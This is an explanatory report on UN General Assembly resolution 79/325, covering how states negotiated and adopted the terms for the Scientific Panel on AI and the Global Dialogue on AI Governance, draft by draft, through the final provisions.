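# UN General Assembly resolution 79/325: the terms of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Scientific Panel on AI

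## September 2024 to March 2025: the mandate and what states first asked for

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out how two new UN bodies on artificial intelligence work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who summarise existing research and serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Assembly's 193 member states adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, about seven months after negotiations opened.

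The ideas for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by the UN Secretary-General. The body recommended both in a September 2024 report, according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. On 22 September 2024, heads of state and government included both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1).

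Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024), the two ambassadors who would run the negotiation, set out the Compact's short instructions in a letter to all UN missions that December. States had committed to establish a multidisciplinary panel within the UN, with balanced geographic representation. The panel would promote scientific understanding by assessing AI's impact, risks and opportunities, and would draw on existing initiatives and research networks. States had also committed to a dialogue involving governments and "all relevant stakeholders", the UN's phrase for companies, academics, civil society and other interested parties. The dialogue would be held alongside existing UN conferences, or "in the margins" of them.

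Almost everything else was open. On 29 January, the United Nations (2025) sent delegations a list of questions. It asked how large the Panel should be, who should govern it, who should nominate and choose its members, what it should assess, and how often. It also asked what the Dialogue should produce, in what format, and with what role for non-governmental participants. Other questions covered how the two bodies should relate to each other and how the UN system could best support them, but none covered who would pay.

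### How the UN negotiates such a text

A modalities resolution is a General Assembly resolution that fixes the members, dates, chairs, outputs and funding of a body or meeting that states have already agreed to set up. Here the modalities included the choice between a panel of governments and a panel of scientists, so the procedural negotiations reopened the political argument that the Compact had postponed.

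Such a resolution does not bind states. The Institut de Droit International (1987), an association of international lawyers, concluded that the UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to make binding rules for relations between states, although its recommendations can help international law develop. The Assembly's decisions do take effect within the UN, so it can create a panel, decide how members join it and instruct the UN Secretariat to serve it. But it cannot oblige any government to follow the Panel's findings or attend the Dialogue.

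For negotiations like these, the President of the Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, often one from a developed and one from a developing country. They hear delegations, write the drafts and look for wording that no delegation will block. Delegations comment on the first full text, called the "zero draft", in meetings called readings. The co-facilitators then issue numbered revisions (Rev1, Rev2 and so on) until they think the text can pass. According to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the zero draft of this resolution went through five readings before Rev1 replaced it.

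The last stage before adoption is often a silence procedure, in which the text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. UN delegations had long used versions of this informally, and the Assembly formalised it in March 2020 so that it could take decisions when the pandemic prevented meetings, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic*. A Secretariat note circulated by the Assembly's President at the time, Muhammad-Bande (2020), says those emergency rules required at least 72 hours of silence and let any member state request a vote. In ordinary negotiations the period can be much shorter. In a letter dated 17 July 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put a late revision of the AI text under silence until 1 p.m. the next day. If no state objects, the text is ready,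 but the Assembly still has to adopt it in a formal meeting.

If no state asks for a vote at that meeting, the resolution passes without one. This is weaker than unanimous support, because a government can let the resolution pass and still put its reservations on record.

The Compact itself had passed this way, but only after objections. *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal political foundation, reports that more than ten states broke silence on it before the summit. At the summit's opening, Russia and five co-sponsors proposed amending the Pact to state that the UN shall not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion carried by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China and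 Iraq. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, and the Compact with it, without a vote.

### The consultations

Philémon Yang, President of the General Assembly, named the co-facilitators for the AI process in a letter of 8 November 2024. They were Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, the permanent representatives to the UN of Costa Rica and Spain. Yang asked them to work closely with member states and to ensure that other stakeholders could participate meaningfully. According to a UN press account, the Secretary-General urged states in the Security Council in December to move swiftly on both the panel and the dialogue.

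Both ambassadors chaired the first meeting in New York on 17 January 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). Delegations gave their general views. At a second meeting on 19 February, they went through the guiding questions. Groups of states had priority and could speak for five minutes each, while individual states had three. The timetable was tight, with a zero draft on 19 March and three readings of it by 24 April.

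Stakeholders had a separate online session on 18 February. The United Nations (2025) invited institutions, companies and individuals to speak for three minutes each. Speakers included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA (2025)), a technology trade association, and Access Now (*Oral Statement*, 2025), a digital rights organisation. Others sent written submissions, including Nabil (2025), the technology policy director of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington, who argued for a limited UN role in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role in AI*.

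### Who should control the Panel

States disagreed most about how the Panel should be governed. Throughout 2025, Iraq spoke for the G77 and China, a negotiating group in which China joins more than 130 developing countries. On 19 February, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The IPCC is primarily an assembly of governments, which meet in plenary, decide which reports to commission and elect a bureau to oversee the work. Scientists write the reports from published research, and the governments then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The G77 and China proposed using much of this structure for AI. Government representatives would make up the plenary, and member states would elect the bureau on the basis of equitable geographical representation. The experts in the working groups would be independent,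 but they would be chosen through a nomination and review process like the IPCC's.

The Group of 77 gave its main reason on 14 March, when it spoke of a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", which it believed required several tiers with defined roles for states and for experts. Behind this was a concern it had raised in its opening statement in January, that many developing countries lack connectivity, skills and expertise, and that AI could widen the divide. It wanted the Panel to inform governments well enough for them to benefit. Although the group did not put it so bluntly, a plenary with a seat for every government would guarantee poor countries a voice, while selection on scientific merit alone might not, because AI expertise is so unevenly spread.

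The group wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly on developing countries, whereas the IPCC does no research of its own. It also wanted annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports on new trends, while the IPCC's main assessments come out years apart. That pace would be hard to reconcile with line-by-line approval by governments. The group never said whether its plenary would approve the Panel's texts, a power that gives governments much of their influence in the IPCC.

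On 17 January, Japan's deputy permanent representative argued that the Panel's members must be independent of both governments and the UN Secretariat because the Panel's purpose was to bring the latest scientific findings to states and others (Mikanagi, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro, Deputy Permanent Representative of Japan*). Japan also insisted that the mandate, terms of reference and length of term of both the Panel and the Dialogue be decided by consensus, which would in effect let any determined state hold them up.

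Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden took a position close to Japan's. Their *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel* (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN, 2025), delivered on 19 February, asked for a governance structure that would ensure independence and transparency, and for a Panel that makes no policy recommendations. The G77 and China had not asked for recommendations either, only for "policy-relevant" assessments. The two sides already agreed on yearly reports, a mix of disciplines and geographical balance.

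### What the Dialogue should be for

The G77 and China wanted governments to lead the Dialogue. In January the group called for "a strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the outcome. By February it was proposing two tracks. Governments would discuss regulatory approaches, voluntary commitments and standard-setting in an intergovernmental track, while academia, industry and civil society would discuss technical and ethical questions in a second track. The group wanted the Dialogue to lead to policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks and mechanisms for international cooperation.

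The Nordic countries saw the Dialogue as a place to compare approaches to AI policy, share information and build capacity, in regular meetings online and in person. They wanted no negotiated outcomes. Japan also wanted a free exchange in which governments respect the expertise of others. It suggested meeting alongside the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN gathering where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy.

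In *Statement by Baltic States during 2nd consultation of the intergovernmental process* (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania named two further hosts: AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, and UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. They wanted to avoid duplication and use the broad participation these events already had. They also wanted attention to the use of AI to manipulate information and interfere in elections, which was not on the G77 and China's list of themes. That list, which the group called incomplete, gave more weight to development and had a single entry under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems".

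The choice of host event would also affect who took part. A forum built around many kinds of participants suited Japan and the Baltic states. The G77 and China accepted that the Dialogue should line up with key UN meetings, but in March the group added the condition that the Dialogue should not rotate between locations if it met only once a year. It argued that rotation could make it harder for developing countries to take part effectively.

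No statement from the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom or Russia has been found in the public record of these months, nor has any that China made separately from the group. The co-facilitators asked delegations to upload their statements to the UN's e-deleGATE platform, and only some missions also posted theirs on open websites. The EU is known to have spoken on 19 February because the Baltic states aligned themselves with its statement.

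Some of the evidence of states' views is indirect. In a text among the papers of the Council of the EU, apparently a draft of the statement for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, participants reaffirm their commitment to the Panel and the Dialogue while avoiding duplication. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* notes that the United States and the United Kingdom rejected the final statement. That statement was long and covered many subjects, so the rejection is poor evidence of what either country thought about the two UN bodies.

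### The elements paper and the reply to it

On 28 February the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, circulated a three-page outline called an "elements paper". In the covering letter they described its contents as points of "broad convergence" and said that delegations should not read it as proposed wording. They had based it on what member states said and wrote, while "considering" the session with stakeholders.

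The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) envisaged a Panel of independent experts, chosen for scientific merit and impartiality and balanced by region, discipline, gender, culture and language. The Panel would monitor emerging developments, give early warning of fast-moving technologies and start targeted research on gaps in capacity-building. It could set up working groups and issue short briefs between its yearly assessments. The Dialogue would cover development and human rights together, actively help developing countries participate and suggest topics to the Panel. A secretariat within the UN would support both the Panel and the Dialogue.

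The paper mentioned neither a plenary of governments nor an elected bureau, although the G77 and China, the largest group in the Assembly, had asked for both nine days earlier. On this point, the "convergence" was among the states that wanted an expert body. In its response on 14 March, the group commended the paper as a good foundation, then set out what it could not accept.

| Question | Elements paper, 28 February | G77 and China, 14 March |
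|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Open nominations under a selection committee | No selection committee; states elect the bureau, and scientists join working groups on merit |
| Timing of reports | At least one assessment a year, with publication before the Dialogue | Too early to fix the order |
| Existing UN meetings on AI | Synergies, "with a view to combining existing meetings and fora" | No combining; the Dialogue should be a platform of its own |
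| Tracks of the Dialogue | "Connected" intergovernmental and multistakeholder tracks | Two tracks, with any links still to discuss |
| Place | Beside UN meetings, including in New York and Geneva | No yearly change of location |
| Outcome of the Dialogue | "Non-binding outputs" | Policy recommendations, shared frameworks, cooperation mechanisms |
| Review | The Compact's high-level review may revisit the structure of both bodies | No high-level review of either body |

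The group explained some of these refusals. It considered a selection committee unnecessary because its own structure already provided for elections and selection criteria. It feared that merging the Dialogue with existing meetings would reduce the Dialogue to "a coordination mechanism" that other UN initiatives on AI could constrain. It objected to "connected" tracks because it thought governments should lead on policy while the other participants supplied technical and ethical insight.

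It gave no reason for refusing a high-level review. The Assembly was already going to review the Compact at the session that opens in September 2027, so the dispute was over whether the design of the Panel and the Dialogue could be changed then. The positions on outcomes were closer than they appear in the table. "Non-binding outputs" could mean either negotiated recommendations or a chair's summary, and the co-facilitators had left that choice for later.

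The group also asked for additions to the paper, including fellowships or training programmes modelled on the IPCC's scholarships, and full transparency towards member states about how both bodies would be funded. It was still consulting internally on the secretariat. The zero draft was due five days later.

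## March to August 2025: the drafts and the compromises

On 19 March the co-facilitators published the zero draft, which turned their February outline into 23 numbered paragraphs. Rev1 came out on 15 May, and delegations read it three times by the end of May. Rev2 followed on 4 June. In the covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) described it as a mix of states' own edits and "bridging proposals" on the points still in dispute. They planned one more consultation, on 11 June, and a silence procedure soon after.

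The G77 and China said they could not support Rev2, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), an article by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks. The group wanted arrangements that prioritised helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and it insisted on the primacy of states. The co-facilitators issued Rev3 on 24 June and Rev4 on 17 July instead of opening a silence procedure.

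### Who picks the Panel

The zero draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) reproduced paragraph by paragraph in its comments, split the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, after inviting nominations from states, stakeholders and networks of AI experts. The Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats shared equally among the UN's regional groups. This gave the G77 and China an elected body, but the Expert Committee held most of the power. The Advisory Committee would "contribute", while the Expert Committee would choose research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the Panel published.

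Civil society worried about that vague verb. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three academics and policy specialists complained that the draft did not specify the nature, timing or weight of the contribution. They feared that an elected committee could "mediate or neutralise the substance of the Panel's outputs". They also doubted that good experts would work unpaid for a panel that was not truly independent.

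Business groups also wanted the Panel free of political interference, but with company scientists on it. ICC liked the small Expert Committee because it could move quickly, and argued that much of the expertise on AI lies in the private sector. CCIA (2025) proposed adding "multistakeholder" before the name of each committee. The civil society letter, by contrast, called for safeguards against "corporate capture" as well as state dominance. Neither Rev2 nor any later published text reserved seats for companies or civil society.

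Rev1 replaced the two committees with a single 40-member Panel and moved the political balance into the selection process. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a project on civil society's role in digital policy, describes an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people. States would nominate ten of them for election by a new "Plenary on AI", and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The Plenary, a subsidiary body of the Assembly, would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work, give the Panel input and decide the date and place of the next Dialogue. This draft came closest to the IPCC-style plenary that the G77 and China had requested in February, although CADE mentions no power to approve reports.

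Three weeks later, the UN General Assembly's Rev2 dropped both new bodies. The Secretary-General would instead hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. "Closed" presumably meant that states could accept or refuse the list but not swap names on it. Rev3 removed the word but kept the method. Rev2 also replaced the Plenary on AI with one discussion a year between the Panel and the full Assembly. Rev3 allowed up to two, and Rev4 specified that the Panel's Co-Chairs would take part. States would therefore still meet the Panel regularly, but without the separate body through which they might have directed it.

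Global Partners Digital called Rev2 a "clear regression" and its appointment process "more state-centric". The second criticism is harder to defend, because Rev1 had let states elect half of the selectors, whereas Rev2 left the choice of names to the Secretary-General. But Rev2 did remove the independent committee that would have stood between the candidates and the UN's political leadership, which supports the first criticism.

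The eligibility rules kept changing until the end:

- **Nominations.** Rev2 and Rev3 promised "due consideration" to nominations from states and from others. The UN General Assembly's Rev4 removed the phrase and referred instead to candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. The final text kept that addition and restored due consideration, but only for states' nominations.
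- **Caps.** Rev2 had none. The UN General Assembly's Rev3 allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and barred UN employees. Rev4 applied the limit to affiliation, meaning a member's employer or institution, so a country with many AI laboratories could have filled any number of seats. The final text caps both. Leaving dual nationals aside, a limit of two per nationality means that the 40 members must come from at least 20 countries.
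- **Disclosure of interests.** The zero draft obliged candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated. Rev2 only "encourages" them to do so, although it extended disclosure through a member's time on the Panel, as the civil society letter had asked. Rev3 made disclosure compulsory again and kept the extension.

Rahimi-Midani (2025) objects in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that the double cap may exclude outstanding people, especially those with two nationalities or overlapping posts. That is a real drawback, but without the nationality cap, a panel chosen for expertise could have drawn heavily on a few countries, as the G77 and China had feared from the start.

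The Panel's task narrowed as well. The zero draft had the Panel "undertaking analysis" and identifying gaps in capacity-building and "model biases". ICC asked for the text to state clearly that the Panel would do no new research. From Rev1 onwards, the Panel would synthesise and analyse existing research, which ended the G77 and China's hope that it could commission studies on developing countries. Rev2 added that the Panel's yearly report must be "non-prescriptive". The zero draft had also listed AI's "capabilities" among the Panel's subjects, alongside opportunities, risks and impacts. Rev2 removed that word, and no later version restored it.

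### What the Dialogue produces

In the zero draft, the Dialogue's only written product was a summary by its two Co-Chairs. ICC welcomed non-binding outcomes because participants could then exchange experience without arguing over wording. The civil society letter also opposed "intergovernmental negotiated outcomes", arguing that they would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN.

Both camps also objected to the zero draft calling the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". ICC thought this might suggest separate tracks for governments and everyone else. It proposed the Compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders", which the later drafts adopted.

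They were less successful at keeping negotiation out. From Rev1 onwards, every known draft envisaged an agreed text on AI governance alongside the Co-Chairs' summaries. From Rev2 onwards, this clause was paragraph 8, and its wording changed in every version.

| Version | What states would agree | Who would lead the work | Relation to the 2027 review of the Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Nothing | Nobody | None |
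| Rev1 | A declaration, adopted by the Assembly | The Dialogue's Co-Chairs | None reported |
| Rev2 | A "substantive chapter" on AI governance | Nobody named | Part of the review |
| Rev3 | A separate resolution | Two new co-facilitators | Adopted before the review |
| Rev4 | A declaration reflecting "common understandings" | The co-facilitators of the review | Input to the review |
| Final text | "Common understandings" | The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue | Input to the review |

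Rev1 would have required the Co-Chairs to consult states informally before each Dialogue meeting in New York, on a declaration for the Assembly to adopt. Rev2 replaced these recurring negotiations with a single chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact, where states would have to divide their attention between AI and the Compact's other subjects and could trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

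Under Rev3, by contrast, the President of the Assembly would appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to consult on a resolution devoted to AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the proposal "proved to be a contentious point" but does not identify the opponents. The Nordic countries probably opposed it, since they had rejected negotiated outcomes in February, and the G77 and China probably supported it, since they wanted a definite result.

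Under Rev4, states would still negotiate, but they would produce a declaration. The clause did not specify who would adopt it. Companies and civil society groups could endorse it, which would have been odd for a text that only governments had negotiated.

The final clause is even looser. It replaces "negotiations" with "consultations" and drops the word "declaration". Stakeholders lost the option of endorsing a finished text, but the Co-Chairs must take their contributions into account beforehand. Under the resolution, States must still "agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". It does not specify what form these understandings must take, so anything from a short list of topics to a long political text could satisfy it.

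### When and where the Dialogue meets

The co-facilitators first wanted the Dialogue to start quickly. The zero draft proposed meetings in New York in September 2025, barely six months later, and in Geneva in 2026. Under the draft, member states could offer to host later sessions.

The civil society letter called the choice of New York "deeply concerning" because of the geopolitical situation and the risks to activists from what it called the Global Majority (roughly, the developing world). It asked for safer and more inclusive locations, such as Geneva. CADE's accounts of Rev1 differ on when the first session would take place. Its May summary puts the session in 2026, alongside AI for Good in Geneva, while CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) says the target in Rev1 was still 2025.

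Rev2 settled the matter by separating the launch from the first session. The President of the Assembly would chair a "side event" in New York in September 2025, during the week when heads of government gather there. The first full Dialogue would be held alongside AI for Good in 2026. The second would be held in New York in 2027, alongside the STI Forum, a yearly UN meeting on science, technology and innovation for development. Rev4 renamed the launch an "informal meeting", and the final text kept this schedule.

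Rev3 also made the Dialogue alternate between Geneva and New York, although the G77 and China had opposed changing the location every year. The group had also wanted the Dialogue to have its own platform, but every draft placed it in the margins of existing UN meetings. By Rev2, the drafts no longer invited other countries to host. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, points out that meeting only in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers. The drafts' only provision for this was wording, added in Rev2, that encouraged donors to pay for travel.

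### Scope: military AI, capacity-building and open source

The zero draft's preamble, which CCIA reproduced, did not mention military AI. Later drafts excluded it in increasingly broad terms. Rev2 described the Compact's commitments as applying "in the non-military domain". In Rev3, the exclusion covered the resolution itself, which "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. A reader could still have argued that this did not limit the Panel's later work. Rev4 removed that ambiguity by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept that extension.

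No published account identifies the states that asked for this. Global Partners Digital warned in June that even Rev2's milder wording could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications, despite their consequences for human rights. Chatham House raised the same problem after the resolution was adopted. None of the published drafts defines the boundary between civilian and military AI, so the Panel would have to decide whether, for example, a study of image recognition may discuss its use in targeting.

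Capacity-building means helping countries acquire skills, computing power and institutions. Rev2 had reduced it to two words in the Dialogue's list of topics, "capacity gaps". It was the central issue for the G77 and China, which helps to explain their refusal that month. Rev3 expanded the two words into a commitment to discuss access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. It also added a paragraph on UN agencies' work in this area and made open-source software, open data and open AI models a new topic for the Dialogue. Open models matter to countries that cannot afford to train their own, because anyone can download and adapt them.

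Rev4 then reworded the paragraph on UN agencies, probably making it weaker. Rev3's sentence began with "decides", the verb the Assembly uses to settle something. In Rev4, the Assembly "stresses" the two bodies' contribution to capacity-building and "encourages" agencies to take it into consideration within their existing resources, so the G77 and China gained a much longer text but no new money. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the new version as stronger because it says the bodies' work "will contribute" to capacity-building, where Rev3 had "shall contribute".

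### The secretariat, funding and review

The zero draft named three organisations to support the new bodies: the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO. The civil society letter asked why the UN human rights office was missing and said the draft mentioned human rights only once. Rev2 removed all the names and directed the Secretary-General to find support "within existing resources". The human rights office never gained a role, but human rights became a separate topic for the Dialogue.

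The zero draft and every later text included voluntary contributions. Rev3 added that they must be public "in the interest of full transparency", which met part of the G77 and China's March request for openness about funding.

The group, which had wanted no review of the Panel and the Dialogue, also won a partial concession on this point. Under the zero draft and Rev2, the 2027 review of the Compact "shall" cover both. From Rev3 onwards, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms of reference.

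Stakeholders had little chance to comment on most of these changes. According to Rahimi-Midani, the co-facilitators invited them twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The second session was on 2 April, six weeks before Rev1, so stakeholders had no official session in which to comment on the Plenary on AI, the military exclusion or any version of the clause on a negotiated text.

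### After the silence deadline

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández called Rev4 the "final draft" when they put it under silence procedure until 18 July, but it did not become the resolution. A copy of the UN's list of negotiating documents on the blog page *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) includes a Rev5 dated 1 August. No public copy of Rev5 has turned up, and the public record does not show who objected to Rev4 or whether any state formally broke the silence.

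Only two paragraphs changed in substance between Rev4 and the text adopted on 26 August, and the changes give some indication of what was in dispute. Paragraph 3 restored states' nominations and the nationality cap, and paragraph 8 replaced the negotiated declaration with common understandings.

These changes favoured different sides. Participation in nominations was one of the G77 and China's priorities, and Rahimi-Midani quotes Iran as insisting that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". The weaker paragraph 8 suited governments that had never wanted the Dialogue to produce a negotiated text. A trade between the two paragraphs would explain the result, but no participant has publicly described one.

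### Adoption on 26 August

According to the UN General Assembly's record, the President of the Assembly submitted the finished text. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. The Emirati newspaper Aletihad quoted Chan Valverde as saying that the UN was reaffirming "its central role in guaranteeing that AI will serve humanity".

Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China and thanked Kenya, which had negotiated on the group's behalf. The group was "pleased to join consensus", but it warned other states not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. It listed these as capacity-building, participation in nominations, "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework. The resolution partly meets the first two. The group had accepted much less on the outcome of the Dialogue than Rev3 provided for.

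Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the agreement "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN remains relevant to fast-moving technology, according to the UN press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU's stated priorities had been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to many kinds of participants.

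It is plausible but uncertain that the United States spoke on the AI text. The press summary mentions "several speakers" but names only Iraq and Denmark. It reports the American delegate's remarks only on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Rahimi-Midani, however, credits the US delegation with stressing the meaningful participation of women and girls, and also cites statements by Iran and China, without saying when any of the three spoke. The United States called for a vote on the Commonwealth resolution, which it alone opposed, but did not call for one on the AI resolution that same morning. It voted against the Panel the following February, as Newsday reported.

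## 26 August 2025: what the resolution provides

The adopted text is four pages long, with a short preamble and twelve numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs 1 to 3 establish the Panel, and paragraphs 4 to 8 establish the Dialogue. Paragraph 9 covers capacity-building, paragraphs 10 and 11 cover staff and funding for both bodies, and paragraph 12 covers their future.

### The Panel

Under paragraph 1, the Panel's 40 members serve for three years. Their yearly report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel could compare studies' findings on mandatory safety testing but could not advise governments to introduce it. The Panel may add thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary.

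The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Unlike the IPCC, the Panel can publish without anyone's approval, as the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel confirms. The Co-Chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and "hear views" from states, but the Panel has no duty to act on those views.

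Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General publishes selection criteria, opens a call for candidates and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria must cover expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by region and gender. The appointments are to be made "in a time-bound manner", but the paragraph sets no deadline. It also has no procedure for replacing a member who resigns.

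The United Kingdom and Iran disagreed about this procedure at the adoption meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *General Assembly* (2025). The United Kingdom said the limit of two members per nationality served only geographic balance and gave no delegation a role in designating members. Iran wanted selection to stay firmly under states' authority. The resolution's wording partly supports both positions, because the Secretary-General draws up the list but the Assembly could refuse to appoint the people on it.

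Rahimi-Midani worried that powerful states could still quietly influence appointments. This is most likely to happen before the list reaches the Assembly, while the Secretary-General is giving states' nominations "due consideration". The published criteria offer some protection, but the resolution does not require the Secretary-General to explain why one candidate made the list and another did not.

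Paragraph 2 requires Panel members to disclose conflicts of interest. It does not disqualify anyone for having one, so an AI company's employee could serve after disclosing the job. It also does not specify who receives the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or who decides when a member should stay out of a discussion.

### The Dialogue

Paragraph 4 makes the Dialogue a platform where governments and other stakeholders discuss international cooperation and share what has worked. Its stated aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides between and within countries. The paragraph lists seven subjects:

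- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- whether different countries' approaches to AI governance can work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

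The word "including" before the list leaves room for other subjects.

Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets annually for up to two days alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each session must include a plenary meeting open to stakeholders, with a segment for high-level government representatives, as well as a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. If each of the 193 member states spoke for three minutes, the statements alone would take almost ten hours of the two days. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, warned against letting the first session become "two days of scripted national statements".

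Paragraph 6 schedules the Dialogue's launch for September 2025 in New York, followed by sessions alongside AI for Good in Geneva in 2026 and the STI Forum in New York in 2027.

For each session, paragraph 7 invites the President of the Assembly to appoint two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The Co-Chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. States do not have to approve the summary, so a disagreement cannot block it, but it also commits no government to anything.

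Paragraph 8 also requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. It contains no rule for deciding when states have agreed and no fallback if they fail. Camelli and de Mooij call the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format", which fits the annual sessions better than these consultations.

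The two analysts also proposed that states use the first two Dialogues to develop a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a much larger product than paragraph 8 requires. Its six annexes would include a common framework for testing the most advanced AI models and a negotiated declaration on AI and information integrity. Paragraph 8 does not prevent states from agreeing to this.

The United States opposed even a short list of common understandings. Its delegate said that states had no need to agree on areas of common understanding, and that negotiating them was inconsistent with keeping the Dialogue a place for "open and frank discussions". The UN transcript of the adoption meeting includes this statement, but the UN press summary omits it. Iran, by contrast, regretted that the resolution did not provide for a negotiated outcome every two years. Because UN consultations of this kind usually aim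 for consensus, the Co-Chairs may need the agreement of the United States, which opposed negotiating common understandings from the start.

### From the Panel's report to the 2027 review

The paragraphs connect the two bodies in a sequence:

1. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue (paragraphs 1(e) and 5).
2. Participants discuss the topics that the Co-Chairs have chosen, and the Co-Chairs summarise the session (paragraph 7).
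3. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue consult states on common understandings, taking into account the summaries and contributions from other stakeholders (paragraph 8).
4. The common understandings feed into the 2027 review of the Compact and into later discussions (paragraph 8).

Paragraph 8 does not mention the Panel's reports, so the Panel's findings could drop out of this sequence before the third step. States can agree on priorities without considering the findings unless the Co-Chairs include them in their summaries or introduce them separately. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation suggests that the 2027 Co-Chairs "can use" the Panel's work to guide their consultations. That would be sensible, but the resolution does not require it.

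The Panel's findings could also reach the review if the Secretary-General draws on them in a progress report. Under the Compact's terms, in the UN's *Follow-up and review action 13*, the review is based on that report and on input from all stakeholders. According to the UN FAQ, the Panel's outputs "will feed into" the review, but no paragraph of the resolution requires this.

The Dialogue has no formal way to set the Panel's agenda. The co-facilitators' February outline would have let the Dialogue suggest topics, but the adopted text does not include this. Participants can still tell the Panel's Co-Chairs informally what they would like it to study. States can also raise topics at the Assembly meetings, where companies and civil society groups have no seat. This separation helps protect the Panel from political requests, but it also means that a developing country that raises a neglected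 problem at the Dialogue has no right to a study of it.

The resolution also sets no publication date for the annual report. The timing matters most to small delegations, which have few specialists to read a long scientific document shortly before a two-day meeting.

The second Dialogue takes place on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, and the high-level review must take place during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens that September. This leaves more time for the third step than the UN FAQ suggests, since the FAQ describes the Dialogue and the review as coinciding. Paragraph 8 fits consultations that continue into the months between them, because it mentions the summaries of previous "Dialogues" in the plural, and only one such summary can exist before the second session ends.

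### What lies outside the mandate

The resolution explicitly excludes military AI from the work of both bodies, though it does so in the preamble rather than in a numbered paragraph. Russia stressed the exclusion at the adoption meeting, arguing that other forums, above all the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, already deal with the most important military questions. Russia therefore supported the exclusion, but it may not have proposed it.

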